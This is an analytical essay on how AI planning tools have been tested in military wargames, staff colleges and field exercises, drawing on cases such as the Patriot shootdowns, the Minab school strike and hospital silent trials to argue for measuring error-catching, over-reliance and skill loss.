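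The students and their instructors also report that the AI-aided groups played nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI played one or two. The AI-aided groups identified 40 per cent more risks and branches (variations on the plan for use if events change). If they played nine turns to the others' two, they found less than a third as many risks and branches per turn (1.4 × 2 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.31). Later turns tend to reveal fewer new risks, so the lower rate is not a failing, but the number of turns greatly overstates what the students gained.

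Officers also had to correct the agent, raising the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated how many missiles a salvo would contain. Earlier versions had favoured the players' own side. A staff that accepted those results would have been overconfident in its plan.

### Marines who asked each other

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, the main problem was that students often did not use the AI tool they were given. The college ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year, and in four of them a small number of students had the tool, which could run different LLMs. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, examines its use through student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

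Students were much more likely to use the tool early in planning, especially in mission analysis, than in later steps. Chapa and Cantu connect this with divergent thinking, the search for new ideas before a team sorts them and chooses. The few students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence may have improved their results, but students who were already getting good answers may also have been more likely to persist.

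Students also used the tool more outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. He expected it to cover the basics of an unfamiliar field but not to add much to what he knew about artillery. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and felt little need for the tool. Those who consulted it often got answers they already knew.

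Students also turned to one another instead of the tool when they wanted to answer a question, debate options or improve their products. Many had been enthusiastic about the tool at first but grew frustrated when they could not get anything useful from their prompts.

Chapa and Cantu see this as a fault in how planning teams are organised. They recommend training, ready-made prompts and checkpoints at which a team must bring in the AI's output, for example when it compares courses of action or assesses risk. Someone worried that headquarters staff will stop arguing could read the same evidence as good news, since the students were still arguing through the problem themselves, as a staff should. The study cannot show which reading is right, because the college did not judge the tool by the quality of the plans. It wanted students to wrestle with something new and learn from their mistakes.

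The usage data also can't show why use fell. The final exercise had the largest teams and put many students in familiar jobs, and by then the tool may have lost its novelty. Any of these could have reduced use. The college could separate the effect of expertise by giving half the students jobs in their own specialities in every exercise. It would also need more than the vendor's logs, which record every query in the same way, even though one query that changes a plan matters more than 50 that don't.

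A more junior Marine school, the Expeditionary Warfare School, took another approach the following academic year. Aich's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* describes an elective there in which students built their own planning tools. About a tenth of the class, 23 students, volunteered. Thirteen finished, each putting in 10 to 80 extra hours, and they produced ten tools good enough to use in the school's exercises. One tool cut the time needed to draw a set of command-and-control diagrams from hours to 20 to 30 minutes. Planning teams that had previously shown the commander one arrangement could now offer several and compare them.

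Students adopted these tools in later planning steps where they had not adopted the general tool, perhaps because the new tools did particular jobs that students already found tedious. The builders' enthusiasm may also explain the adoption, since they were volunteers, and Aich, who directed the elective, does not report how many of their classmates used the tools.

### Frontlines of Rasputitsa

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, trains the alliance's headquarters. On 28 November 2025 it held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre wanted to find out whether people and AI could work together in professional wargames, and what it would need before using AI in its own training and planning.

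The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) lists four AI functions that the experiment assessed: applying the rules and deciding the results of moves, helping the players, running one side on its own, and generating scenarios.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, the AI played a complete game alone and produced a coherent narrative of the campaign, but it made critical procedural errors. In the second, people and AI played together, and the AI was better at teaching the rules than at carrying them out. For the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format and tested the AI again. It followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

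This was useful formative evaluation, because the organisers found a fault, changed one part of the arrangement and tested it again. But they had also had two earlier phases to learn how to work with the AI, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement. A game with unfamiliar rules would show whether the improvement carried over. The centre published no numbers, such as illegal moves per turn. Its findings concern the AI's performance, and do not show whether the players understood the campaign better or made different decisions because of the AI.

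The first phase also shows that a staff using AI to test courses of action risks trusting a plan that worked only because the AI made a wrong ruling. In the river-crossing example, suppose that replacing a damaged bridge section takes six hours, but the AI rules that it takes two. The brigade's plan survives the war game, and the staff is falsely reassured. A well-told account of the battle makes the error harder to notice. Before any staff relies on the AI's rulings, an assessor can check for such errors by giving it a few moves with known results, including some that the rules forbid.

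The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* describes a wargame about an Arctic crisis in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries. The AI behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on the attachés, but it was poor at modelling the psychology of leaders and the friction inside institutions. A plan tested only against such an opponent might fail against one that acts on impulse or whose orders go astray.

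The Joint Warfare Centre has since begun using AI to organise its exercises. Its commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, told a conference that AI had helped on a small scale with Steadfast Deterrence, a large headquarters exercise due to start in May 2026. *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (Magnuson, 2026) reports that assessing such an exercise afterwards takes 200 to 250 people. Von Butler thinks AI could reduce this to 20 or 30, although he expects the assessment to still require human judgement. The smaller team would probably report sooner, but if the cuts include people who watch the planning, fewer observers will be present when an officer defends a plan by citing the AI tool's favourable evaluation.

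### Three orders in ten days

The fullest account of AI in a working field headquarters is *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, published by the Modern War Institute and written by three captains on the staff of the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division. It describes the brigade's planning in April 2026, during ten days of fighting against the resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours. Each operation would have had to begin at least 69 hours after the division's order arrived to leave the battalions two thirds of the available time.

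When that order came in, one AI tool extracted its tasks, limits and deadlines, and another drafted parts of the mission analysis. The captains write that the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour, while the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says it took less than half an hour.

Around the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead planner talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers broke in with details. One tool transcribed the discussion, and 30 minutes later another had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The captains consider this the most important use they found.

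In the War College game, the officers worked on a plan supplied by the tool. At Fort Polk, the tool wrote up the officers' own plan, so they had committed to an idea before they saw any draft, which should reduce anchoring. The transcript would also help an outsider in a reconstruction drill find out who had proposed what.

The lead planner built the courses of action by hand at the map with Bell and the operations officer, and nobody asked an AI tool for options. Bell told reporters the reason was that LLMs "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The captains instead cited doctrine, under which the commander and staff decide what matters most in a battle and how much risk to take.

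If a better model, or one connected to mapping software, could reason properly about terrain, Bell's technical reason would no longer apply, but the captains' reason would. The brigade did not test either reason at Fort Polk, since it did not have AI draft courses of action there to compare with the officers' own. A unit that copies the rule should know which reason it is adopting, or it may drop the rule after the next software update without discussing it.

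The brigade used AI to challenge its plans. The executive officer asked a tool for awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and brought them to a staff coordination meeting. This gave officers questions to debate without an answer already proposed by the tool.

### What the brigade did with the time

In a June press interview, published as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), Bell said the staff spent a little over four hours on average wargaming its plans. Army trainers see many divisions skip this step, so the brigade put at least some of the time it saved into testing its plans.

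Many claims about planning speed cover only the time taken to finish a draft, but in this rotation the battalions also got more time to prepare the defence. Bell said that brigades at Fort Polk usually publish their defence order at about the time Geronimo's reconnaissance begins. His brigade finished its order 72 hours earlier. The battalions built every obstacle in the plan, rehearsed, and then added more obstacles. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots.

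Bell could not know how much of this was due to AI. The brigade also brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment. Geronimo never found either of the brigade's command posts, so the staff could plan without coming under attack. The brigade had also spent a year building AI into its work, and a staff that practises planning for a year should get faster with any software. The comparison with other brigades rests on Bell's general knowledge of what happens at Fort Polk. The training centre could provide a better comparison, because many brigades go there and face the same opponent. If the centre recorded when each brigade issued its orders and which AI tools it used, researchers could begin to separate the effect of the tools from other influences.

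The intelligence section's tool is even harder to judge. In ten days it processed more than 25,000 reports from drone sensors, about one every 35 seconds around the clock. No section could have read them all carefully, so AI may have been the only practical way to use them, but this also means nobody knows what the tool left out. An assessor could draw 200 reports at random, have an intelligence officer mark the important ones, and count how many of those had reached the section's running estimate.

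### The errors that section chiefs caught

The Modern War Institute article is unusually frank about the AI tools' mistakes. The tools gave units the wrong designations and inverted phase lines (map lines that commanders use to coordinate movement). They also invented plausible names for control measures (the boundaries, checkpoints and other markings that tell units where they may move and fire). Their estimates of movement times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any one of these errors in an issued order could lead soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a link-up. At the river crossing, an hour's error could put a column of vehicles on the bank in daylight before the bridge was open.

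The captains say the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as checked, and they credit this to training and discipline, "not luck". The captains may well be right, but they can list only the errors that somebody caught, and they do not report how many were caught. Nobody had planted errors, so there was no known total to compare with.

An assessor can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two officers check the same order separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and eight appear on both lists. The second officer found eight of the first officer's 12, or two thirds. If that is also the officer's success rate for errors in general, the ten errors are two thirds of the total:

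12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The officers found 14 different errors between them, so about one remains. If only four errors had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and the officers would have missed about 12.

The method assumes that the officers check independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Both officers are likely to miss polished, plausible errors, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. Even so, the calculation takes one extra officer's time and can use a real order from an exercise. The assessor can also ask the battalions which parts of the order they had to query, since those queries will have revealed some of the errors the officers missed.

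### Named validators and planning without the tools

The captains propose three controls that a brigade should set up before it adopts AI: a single authoritative source for the current plan, a process for tracking versions of each document, and a named validator for each class of product. For instance, one officer might answer for timelines and another for the intelligence annex.

The controls depend on one another. The captains describe how every refinement of a plan changes its timelines, task lists and rehearsal materials, and they used AI to keep up. A validator may approve the bridge timetable at midnight, and a tool may then rewrite it at one o'clock after someone moves a phase line. Without version control, the order could still carry the approval given to the old timetable. Approval should therefore apply to one version and lapse when that version changes.

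When validation is divided by product, two annexes can each look correct to the officers who check them and still contradict each other. Someone has to check that the annexes agree, and the captains' proposal would be stronger if it named that person too.

They write that a brigade using AI without these controls is worse off than one that uses no AI. Their experience makes this plausible but does not test it, because they observed only one brigade, which had disciplined section chiefs. A test would compare staffs using the same tool, some with named validators and some without, and count the errors in the orders they issue.

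The captains' other main proposal is that units assume connections will fail, find out which tools still work on a poor connection, and rehearse planning without the rest. Bell described communications during the rotation as contested, but the captains write that the AI tools ran in a benign, connected and unclassified environment. They consider cloud-hosted commercial models as critical a dependency as water or fuel. They also distinguish between adopting AI and depending on it, and they regard a staff that cannot plan without its tools as dependent.

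The brigade already trained its infantry in a similar way. Early in his command, Bell watched a squad leader radio someone about ten metres away. He then required every unit in live-fire training to do its first runs without digital systems and add them later. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reports that Bell wants technology to help soldiers, who "still have to be able to fight without it".

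Neither Bell nor the captains describe the staff planning one of its three orders by hand. Doing so would have been worthwhile, because it would have shown whether the staff had kept its skills and provided a baseline for the other two orders. The comparison would have been rough, since the missions would have differed, but the baseline would have come from the brigade's own officers, working in the same woods and just as short of sleep.

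### What participants are in a position to know

Participants are good witnesses to how something happens. An outside observer might record that a draft took 30 minutes, but an officer who was there can explain that it began with a colleague talking at a map. Participants can also establish that a type of failure occurs. Their accounts from Fort Polk, for example, show that a planning tool can invent a control measure.

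Participants' accounts are poor evidence of how often something happens or what would have happened otherwise. Participants also choose whether to publish, and a brigade whose tools failed on the first night has less reason to do so. The public accounts therefore probably lean towards success, except those from institutions that set out to issue warnings.

Observations that run against a writer's own argument deserve the most weight. The captains want the Army to use AI aggressively in several planning steps, yet they list errors that could kill soldiers. Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to use more AI, yet they report that students often preferred to ask each other. Wilcox and Metcalf warn against leaning on AI, yet they include the students who ended up far from its recommendation.

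Comparing results with and without AI does not help much if practice could explain the difference. In September 2025, the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, a NATO-affiliated body in Slovenia, had players fight the same historical battle twice in a day, once without AI and once with it. They repeated both runs on the second day with mountain troops in place of ordinary infantry. The centre's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports that AI significantly improved the results, but gives no figures. The run with AI apparently came second each day, so practice could explain the improvement, as in the first Air Force sprint. Reversing the order on the second day would have helped separate the effect of AI from that of practice without requiring extra runs.

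### When officers lean on a tool and when they ignore it

The War College team relied on its tool too much, while the Marines largely neglected theirs. Several differences could explain this. The War College team asked its tool for a solution before developing its own. The Marines had colleagues at the table who could answer their questions. They also used the tool mostly to fill gaps in their knowledge, and asking for basic facts about logistics does not commit anyone to a plan. Only a few of the Marines had the tool, so much of the planning would have happened without it.

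Expertise is a common factor in these cases. The artillery officer was keenest to use the tool in fields he didn't know. At the Expeditionary Warfare School, Aich observed that students who were weaker at planning often missed flaws in polished output, while stronger planners found them quickly. Together, these observations suggest that officers are most willing to use a tool where they are least able to check it. The cadets tested at West Point fit this pattern, since they were better than the public at identifying aircraft and were misled less often by wrong advice. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs who caught the errors were checking work in their own fields.

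The tool may therefore be riskiest when an expert is missing. If the brigade's engineer is wounded, the remaining officers will want the tool's help with bridging more, but none of them can judge its answers. The headquarters should decide in advance who will check those answers, even if it has to be an engineer in another unit.

Ignoring a planning tool also carries risks. The supply planners at the staff college had missed the fuel shortage, although it was in their own field. Experts who ignore a tool because its output usually repeats what they know will also miss any new information it provides.

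Over-reliance and neglect can also exist in the same staff, because how often officers consult a tool is separate from how readily they believe it. Suppose a tool answers one question in ten wrongly. One staff asks it 80 questions, receives eight wrong answers and accepts two of them. Another asks only 20, mostly outside its officers' specialities, receives two wrong answers and accepts both. Both staffs accept two errors, though the second used the tool a quarter as much. An evaluator who measured only usage would see that the second staff neglected the tool, but not that it believed the tool too readily.

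If the checkpoints that Chapa and Cantu recommend made the second staff ask 80 questions, and the staff remained as trusting, it would accept eight wrong answers. It would also receive 54 more correct ones, so the checkpoints might still be worthwhile, but the college would want to improve how the staff checks answers first. Chapa and Cantu also recommend that officers compare their own analysis with the AI's. This is safer than starting from the AI's draft, provided that the officers finish their own analysis first.

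A staff college could test these explanations directly. It would give half the officers jobs in their own specialities and half jobs outside them. Within each half, some would see the tool's draft at the start and others only after writing their own plan. Every draft would contain one dangerous error and one useful warning that the officers were unlikely to think of. An officer who trusts the tool too much will keep the error, and one who ignores it will miss the warning.

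## Whether early testing finds the problems that appear in service

Experiments, wargames and field rotations have exposed faults in AI planning tools before those faults could lead to deaths. It is harder to show that finding them early prevents harm later. The best evidence comes from an older air defence system and from hospitals.

### What would count as proof

To prove that an early assessment prevented harm, someone would have to show that testers recorded the risk before the tool entered service, that the record led to a change, and that the changed tool did less harm than the original would have.

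Evaluators can almost never tell whether fixing a problem found in early testing prevented harm in service. Suppose an exercise reveals that a brigade's planning tool puts its assumption that the river will not rise where readers can easily miss it, and the developer moves all assumptions to the top of the draft. A year later the brigade crosses a real river without losing anyone. The change may have saved lives, or the river may have stayed low, or an engineer may have noticed the problem anyway. Nobody would investigate which explanation is right, because inquiries follow accidents.

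Armed forces often classify their test reports, so the public hears about a test mainly when something has gone wrong and the test comes up in an inquiry. Counting the known cases would therefore make early testing look less useful than it is.

Hindsight can make early testing look better at predicting failures than it was, because after an accident someone can usually find an old warning that fits. If testers had listed 100 risks and given them equal weight, and one of them later killed people, the list would show little foresight. An assessor who wants credit for a warning should rank it against the others, state how likely the failure is and say what should change.

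An exercise can supply some of the missing evidence. Half the staffs would use the original tool and half the corrected one on the same problem, including the rising river, and observers would count the orders each group issued that contained the false assumption. The difference between the two counts would measure the errors the correction prevented in the exercise, which is about as close as an assessor can get to measuring the harm avoided in war.

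### Patriot before and after 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose software classifies objects in the sky and can engage them largely automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so 18 per cent hit friendly aircraft.

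The Army already knew about part of the problem. According to Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, a series of operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that there had never been enough resolve to fix it.

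The pre-war record is much clearer about the equipment than about the crews' reliance on it. Hawley writes that designers and testers paid little explicit attention to which tasks the automation left to people, whether people could perform them, and how reliable the crew and software were together. That reliance became a subject of study only after the shootdowns, when the general commanding the Army's air defence centre asked for help with what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation".

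Hawley's team traced that trust to choices made years earlier. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged a culture of reacting fast and not questioning the system. Training was mostly rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 only nine Iraqi missiles arrived, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

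The board was more cautious about causes, saying there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Hawley's team had set out to explain how the Army reached a point where the incidents were "almost inevitable", which made them more likely to find a chain of earlier mistakes. In a later report, Hawley (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly sorties would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one:

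1 − (1 − 1/20,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers would need about 61,000 sorties to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one shootdown, about one and a half times the number flown in the whole war. Waiting for a shootdown is therefore a poor way to test. Misclassifications are more common, and testers can produce them on purpose. They could have fed crews false missile tracks and counted how many crews questioned them. An assessor of a planning tool can likewise plant errors and count how many users question them.

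Testing can find a serious fault before a war, but finding it may not help. With Patriot, the Army had a record of the fault but did not make the necessary changes. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them did any damage, so keeping it out of the war would have been the wrong remedy. The recommended remedies were more operator control and better-trained crews. When the Army later tested a major software upgrade, it asked Hawley's team to evaluate how people performed with the new software.

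Breaking Defense quotes Hawley as concluding that, with a poorly trained crew, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". A planning staff that approves whatever its tool drafts is in much the same position, although it usually has hours to notice a mistake, while a Patriot crew may have seconds.

### What investigators have shown about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least one US missile struck a primary school in Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that more than 100 children were killed. In July, over 120 days later, the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings.

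AI's general role in the campaign is well established. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to prioritise targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes what AI had to do with the school.

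The first accounts attributed the strike to old data. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a New York Times report that military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the targeting data was outdated. Former officials told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault, and according to Military Times they pointed to stale data that people had curated and fed into Maven. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, investigators found two central failures: the military had missed an intelligence analyst's years-old note about the site, and its systems did not share information with one another.

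A September Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline overstates this finding, since AI was one of several factors the officials named. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the review was still unpublished.

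These accounts are compatible. Maven could have passed on an old record that people had failed to correct, and officers could have checked its recommendation less carefully than an analyst's. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much each failure contributed until it publishes its findings.

It is also not public whether anyone had tested for such reliance beforehand. Military Times cites Pentagon data, reported in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Those results are useful warnings about image recognition, but a tool can identify a building correctly and still have no information that children now use it. A tester could look for that weakness by putting an outdated record in the main database and the correction in a separate system,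 then checking whether the correction reached the officer who approved the target.

A targeting tool proposes places to strike, and officers can approve or reject them one by one, perhaps hundreds in a day. A planning tool instead produces a plan whose parts depend on one another, and staffs normally discuss it before anyone acts. Minab is therefore weak evidence about how often planning tools will mislead a staff. The missed note is more relevant, because a planning staff also keeps information in several systems and may assume its tool has searched them all.

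Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks could help if they use independent and current sources, but a second AI tool that reads the same old record would only confirm it. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

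### What NATO has published about Maven's tests

NATO's August 2026 announcement about its own Maven, first made on 30 June, gives no error rates, user measurements or list of faults found and fixed during the year of tests that preceded it. It quotes a general saying that the Steadfast Deterrence exercise in May tested automated scripting and the responses of the opposing force. Those functions help run an exercise, so testing them does not show how a staff plans with the system.

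The NATO agency that had helped deliver Maven formally reported in a letter to the alliance's military headquarters that the system met all its requirements. NATO does not describe those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned how officers use the tool.

Much of the testing took place while the system was already in use. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reported that the alliance awarded the contract six months after outlining its requirements and expected to begin using Maven within another 30 days. The system has also kept changing. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that users built and deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025, or about one a week. Tests completed before an application was added could not have covered it.

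SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes an eight-person team, soon to double in size, behind a system with more than 10,000 users. The team's AI chief says that if a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag can automatically keep it out of the targeting workflow. A similar tag, if someone had applied it, might have carried the Minab analyst's note to the people who needed it.

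The public record shows only that NATO tested Maven and accepted it. It does not show that the tests found a problem in how staffs work, or that fixing one prevented harm. The tests may still have been thorough, and secrecy about a wartime system is reasonable.

### What defence test programmes find early

Experienced auditors think testers are usually brought in too late. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that leading test practices, which include involving testers early, were largely missing from the Pentagon's policies for two acquisition routes that account for most of its spending on weapon systems. Two Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

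Operational tests have stopped a bad system before it was used in a war. The Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun with an automated radar, performed poorly in tests in the early 1980s. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger acted on the results and cancelled it in 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Earlier tests might have saved most of that money, although nobody can say how many soldiers the gun would have failed to protect. It is also easier to show that a gun doesn't work than to show that a tool that works well makes a staff less attentive.

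The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have examined that harder problem in two committee reports. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treated trust, shared awareness, bias and training as open research questions for military teams, so testers lack settled methods for measuring some of what they need to. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023) found that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard, repeatable way to test AI. The published results of the Las Vegas sprints, held two years later, show that they still measured the software's quality better than the team's.

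### Silent trials and early use in medicine

Hospitals have better records because they usually learn what happened to each patient. In a silent trial, a medical AI runs on real patients as they arrive, but doctors do not see its predictions. Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran one at a children's hospital in Toronto, using a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants.

The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child with the condition above one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The kidney model scored 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers traced the fall to changes in the children's ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

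This comes close to full proof. The researchers recorded a failure before any doctor relied on the model, and changed the model in response. They did not observe the harm avoided, but a model no better than guessing could hardly have helped the children and might have misled their doctors.

A headquarters could run a silent trial cheaply. The tool would process the same real orders as a working staff without showing them its drafts, and an evaluator would later compare those drafts with the staff's own work. If the tool missed the flood warning, no battalion would be harmed. But a silent trial cannot reveal automation bias or anchoring, because the staff never see the drafts that might influence them.

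Faults in the workflow appear once people use the tool. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system had matched specialists in earlier tests, but in its first six months in the clinics it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses had taken many of these in rooms they could not fully darken. Patients whose images were rejected could be referred to a distant hospital, and slow internet connections made patients wait longer. The researchers found these problems while use was still limited, early enough to change how the clinics worked.

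An American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did worse. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, yet raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The study did not count alerts that came after sepsis had begun, which partly explains why the developer's own figures were better. Each hospital could have found the false alarms with a silent trial before switching the alerts on.

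DECIDE-AI, a medical guideline published in 2022, covers the small early trials in real clinics that come between a silent trial and a large one. It lists 17 AI-specific items that researchers should report, including how people used the system and what errors occurred. Armed forces have no public equivalent for planning tools.

Hospitals have also shown how to measure a tool's effect during roll-out. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied an alert for deteriorating patients that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, introduced in stages at 19 hospitals. Remote nurses screened the alerts so that ward staff would not have to handle them all. Among patients whose condition met the alert threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was about 16 per cent lower in hospitals that had the system than in those still waiting for it.

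NATO is still installing Maven in its subordinate headquarters, so it could make a similar comparison. Evaluators would record errors, planning times and objections at every headquarters from the start, then compare the headquarters that had the system with those still waiting for it. The result would be rougher than Kaiser's, because headquarters are few and differ greatly, and no plan has an outcome as clear as a patient's survival.

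### When the tool changes after the test

One objection to all such testing is that the tool in service will soon differ from the one tested. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so several could be replaced during a six-month study of staff habits. Henninger, then the nominee to run the Pentagon's test office, told senators in 2025 that AI-enabled systems "evolve rapidly, even after fielding".

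Some results go out of date much faster than others. A new model can immediately change the tool's error rate, but the engineer may remain absent from the meeting where officers develop the plan through many updates, because that does not depend on the model's version. An evaluator can therefore repeat the software tests after every update, and repeat the slower tests with people only when something relevant to them changes.

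| What changed | What to repeat | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same data and screens | A fixed set of past orders with known errors | Hours, with no staff |
| A data source or the length of summaries | The fixed set, then a silent trial beside a working staff | Days |
| The tool now drafts a step that officers used to do | An exercise with planted errors and a comparison staff | Weeks |
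| The headquarters cuts posts or most of its officers move on | Planning without the tool, and tracing decisions to their sources | One exercise |

The fixed set has to be large. If the old version makes a serious error in 2 per cent of orders and the new one in 4 per cent, an evaluator needs about 1,100 orders for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No staff could work through that many variants, but a computer can easily generate and process them. The evaluator should withhold some of them from the developer, who might otherwise tune the tool to the test. If the new version is markedly better, the evaluator should also run a new trial with people, because officers may check a more accurate tool less carefully.

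CSET recommends regularly certifying units that use AI for decisions and having them share their performance data with testers. Operators involved in lethal decisions would also have to pass an examination. Repeated certification would catch changes that a single approval misses. It could also become a formality if a unit keeps its certificate whatever the results, so someone needs the authority to restore the previous version of the tool.

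### Observed users and slow habits

People behave differently when someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) put electronic counters on hand-sanitiser dispensers in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used the dispensers about three times as often when they could see an auditor. The share of planted errors that officers catch while an evaluator watches is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what they would catch unobserved. To reduce this effect, evaluators can use software logs, which are less intrusive than an observer, and can plant errors in some exercises without announcing it if the commander agrees.

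Habits can take longer to change than a trial lasts. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Even so, the result suggests that people can lose a skill within months of getting a tool that supports it.

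A two-week exercise would miss such a loss in an intelligence section. Assessors can measure how well officers plan unaided before they get the tool and set a date to measure it again, but the second result will come only after the tool is in use. Assessment of slow effects like this therefore has to continue in the first headquarters that use the tool.

### The price of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. Hegseth argued for speed in a November 2025 speech quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If a tool would help staffs avoid serious mistakes, they will keep making those mistakes during every month of testing.

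Whether delaying a tool to test it reduces errors overall depends on numbers that nobody has before the test. Suppose a tool prevents four serious planning errors a month across an army and causes two, and that two months of testing would lead to a change that halves the errors it causes. Fielding the tool at once would prevent a net two errors a month, so the delay would result in four more errors. The corrected tool would prevent a net three a month, one more than the original, so it would take four months after fielding to make up for the delay, and a short war could be over by then.

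If the same tool causes six errors a month instead of two, it makes planning worse from the first day, and the two months of testing are worthwhile immediately. Commanders cannot tell from a good demonstration whether their tool will cause two errors a month or six.

Armed forces can also test a tool while introducing it in stages. A silent trial can run while developers finish the software. One headquarters can then use the tool with evaluators present while the others plan as before, which limits the harm from a bad tool and shortens the delay in fielding a good one.

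### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the Pentagon's independent office for judging whether new systems work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and projected savings of $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so the office lost fewer working staff than the 96 posts cut.

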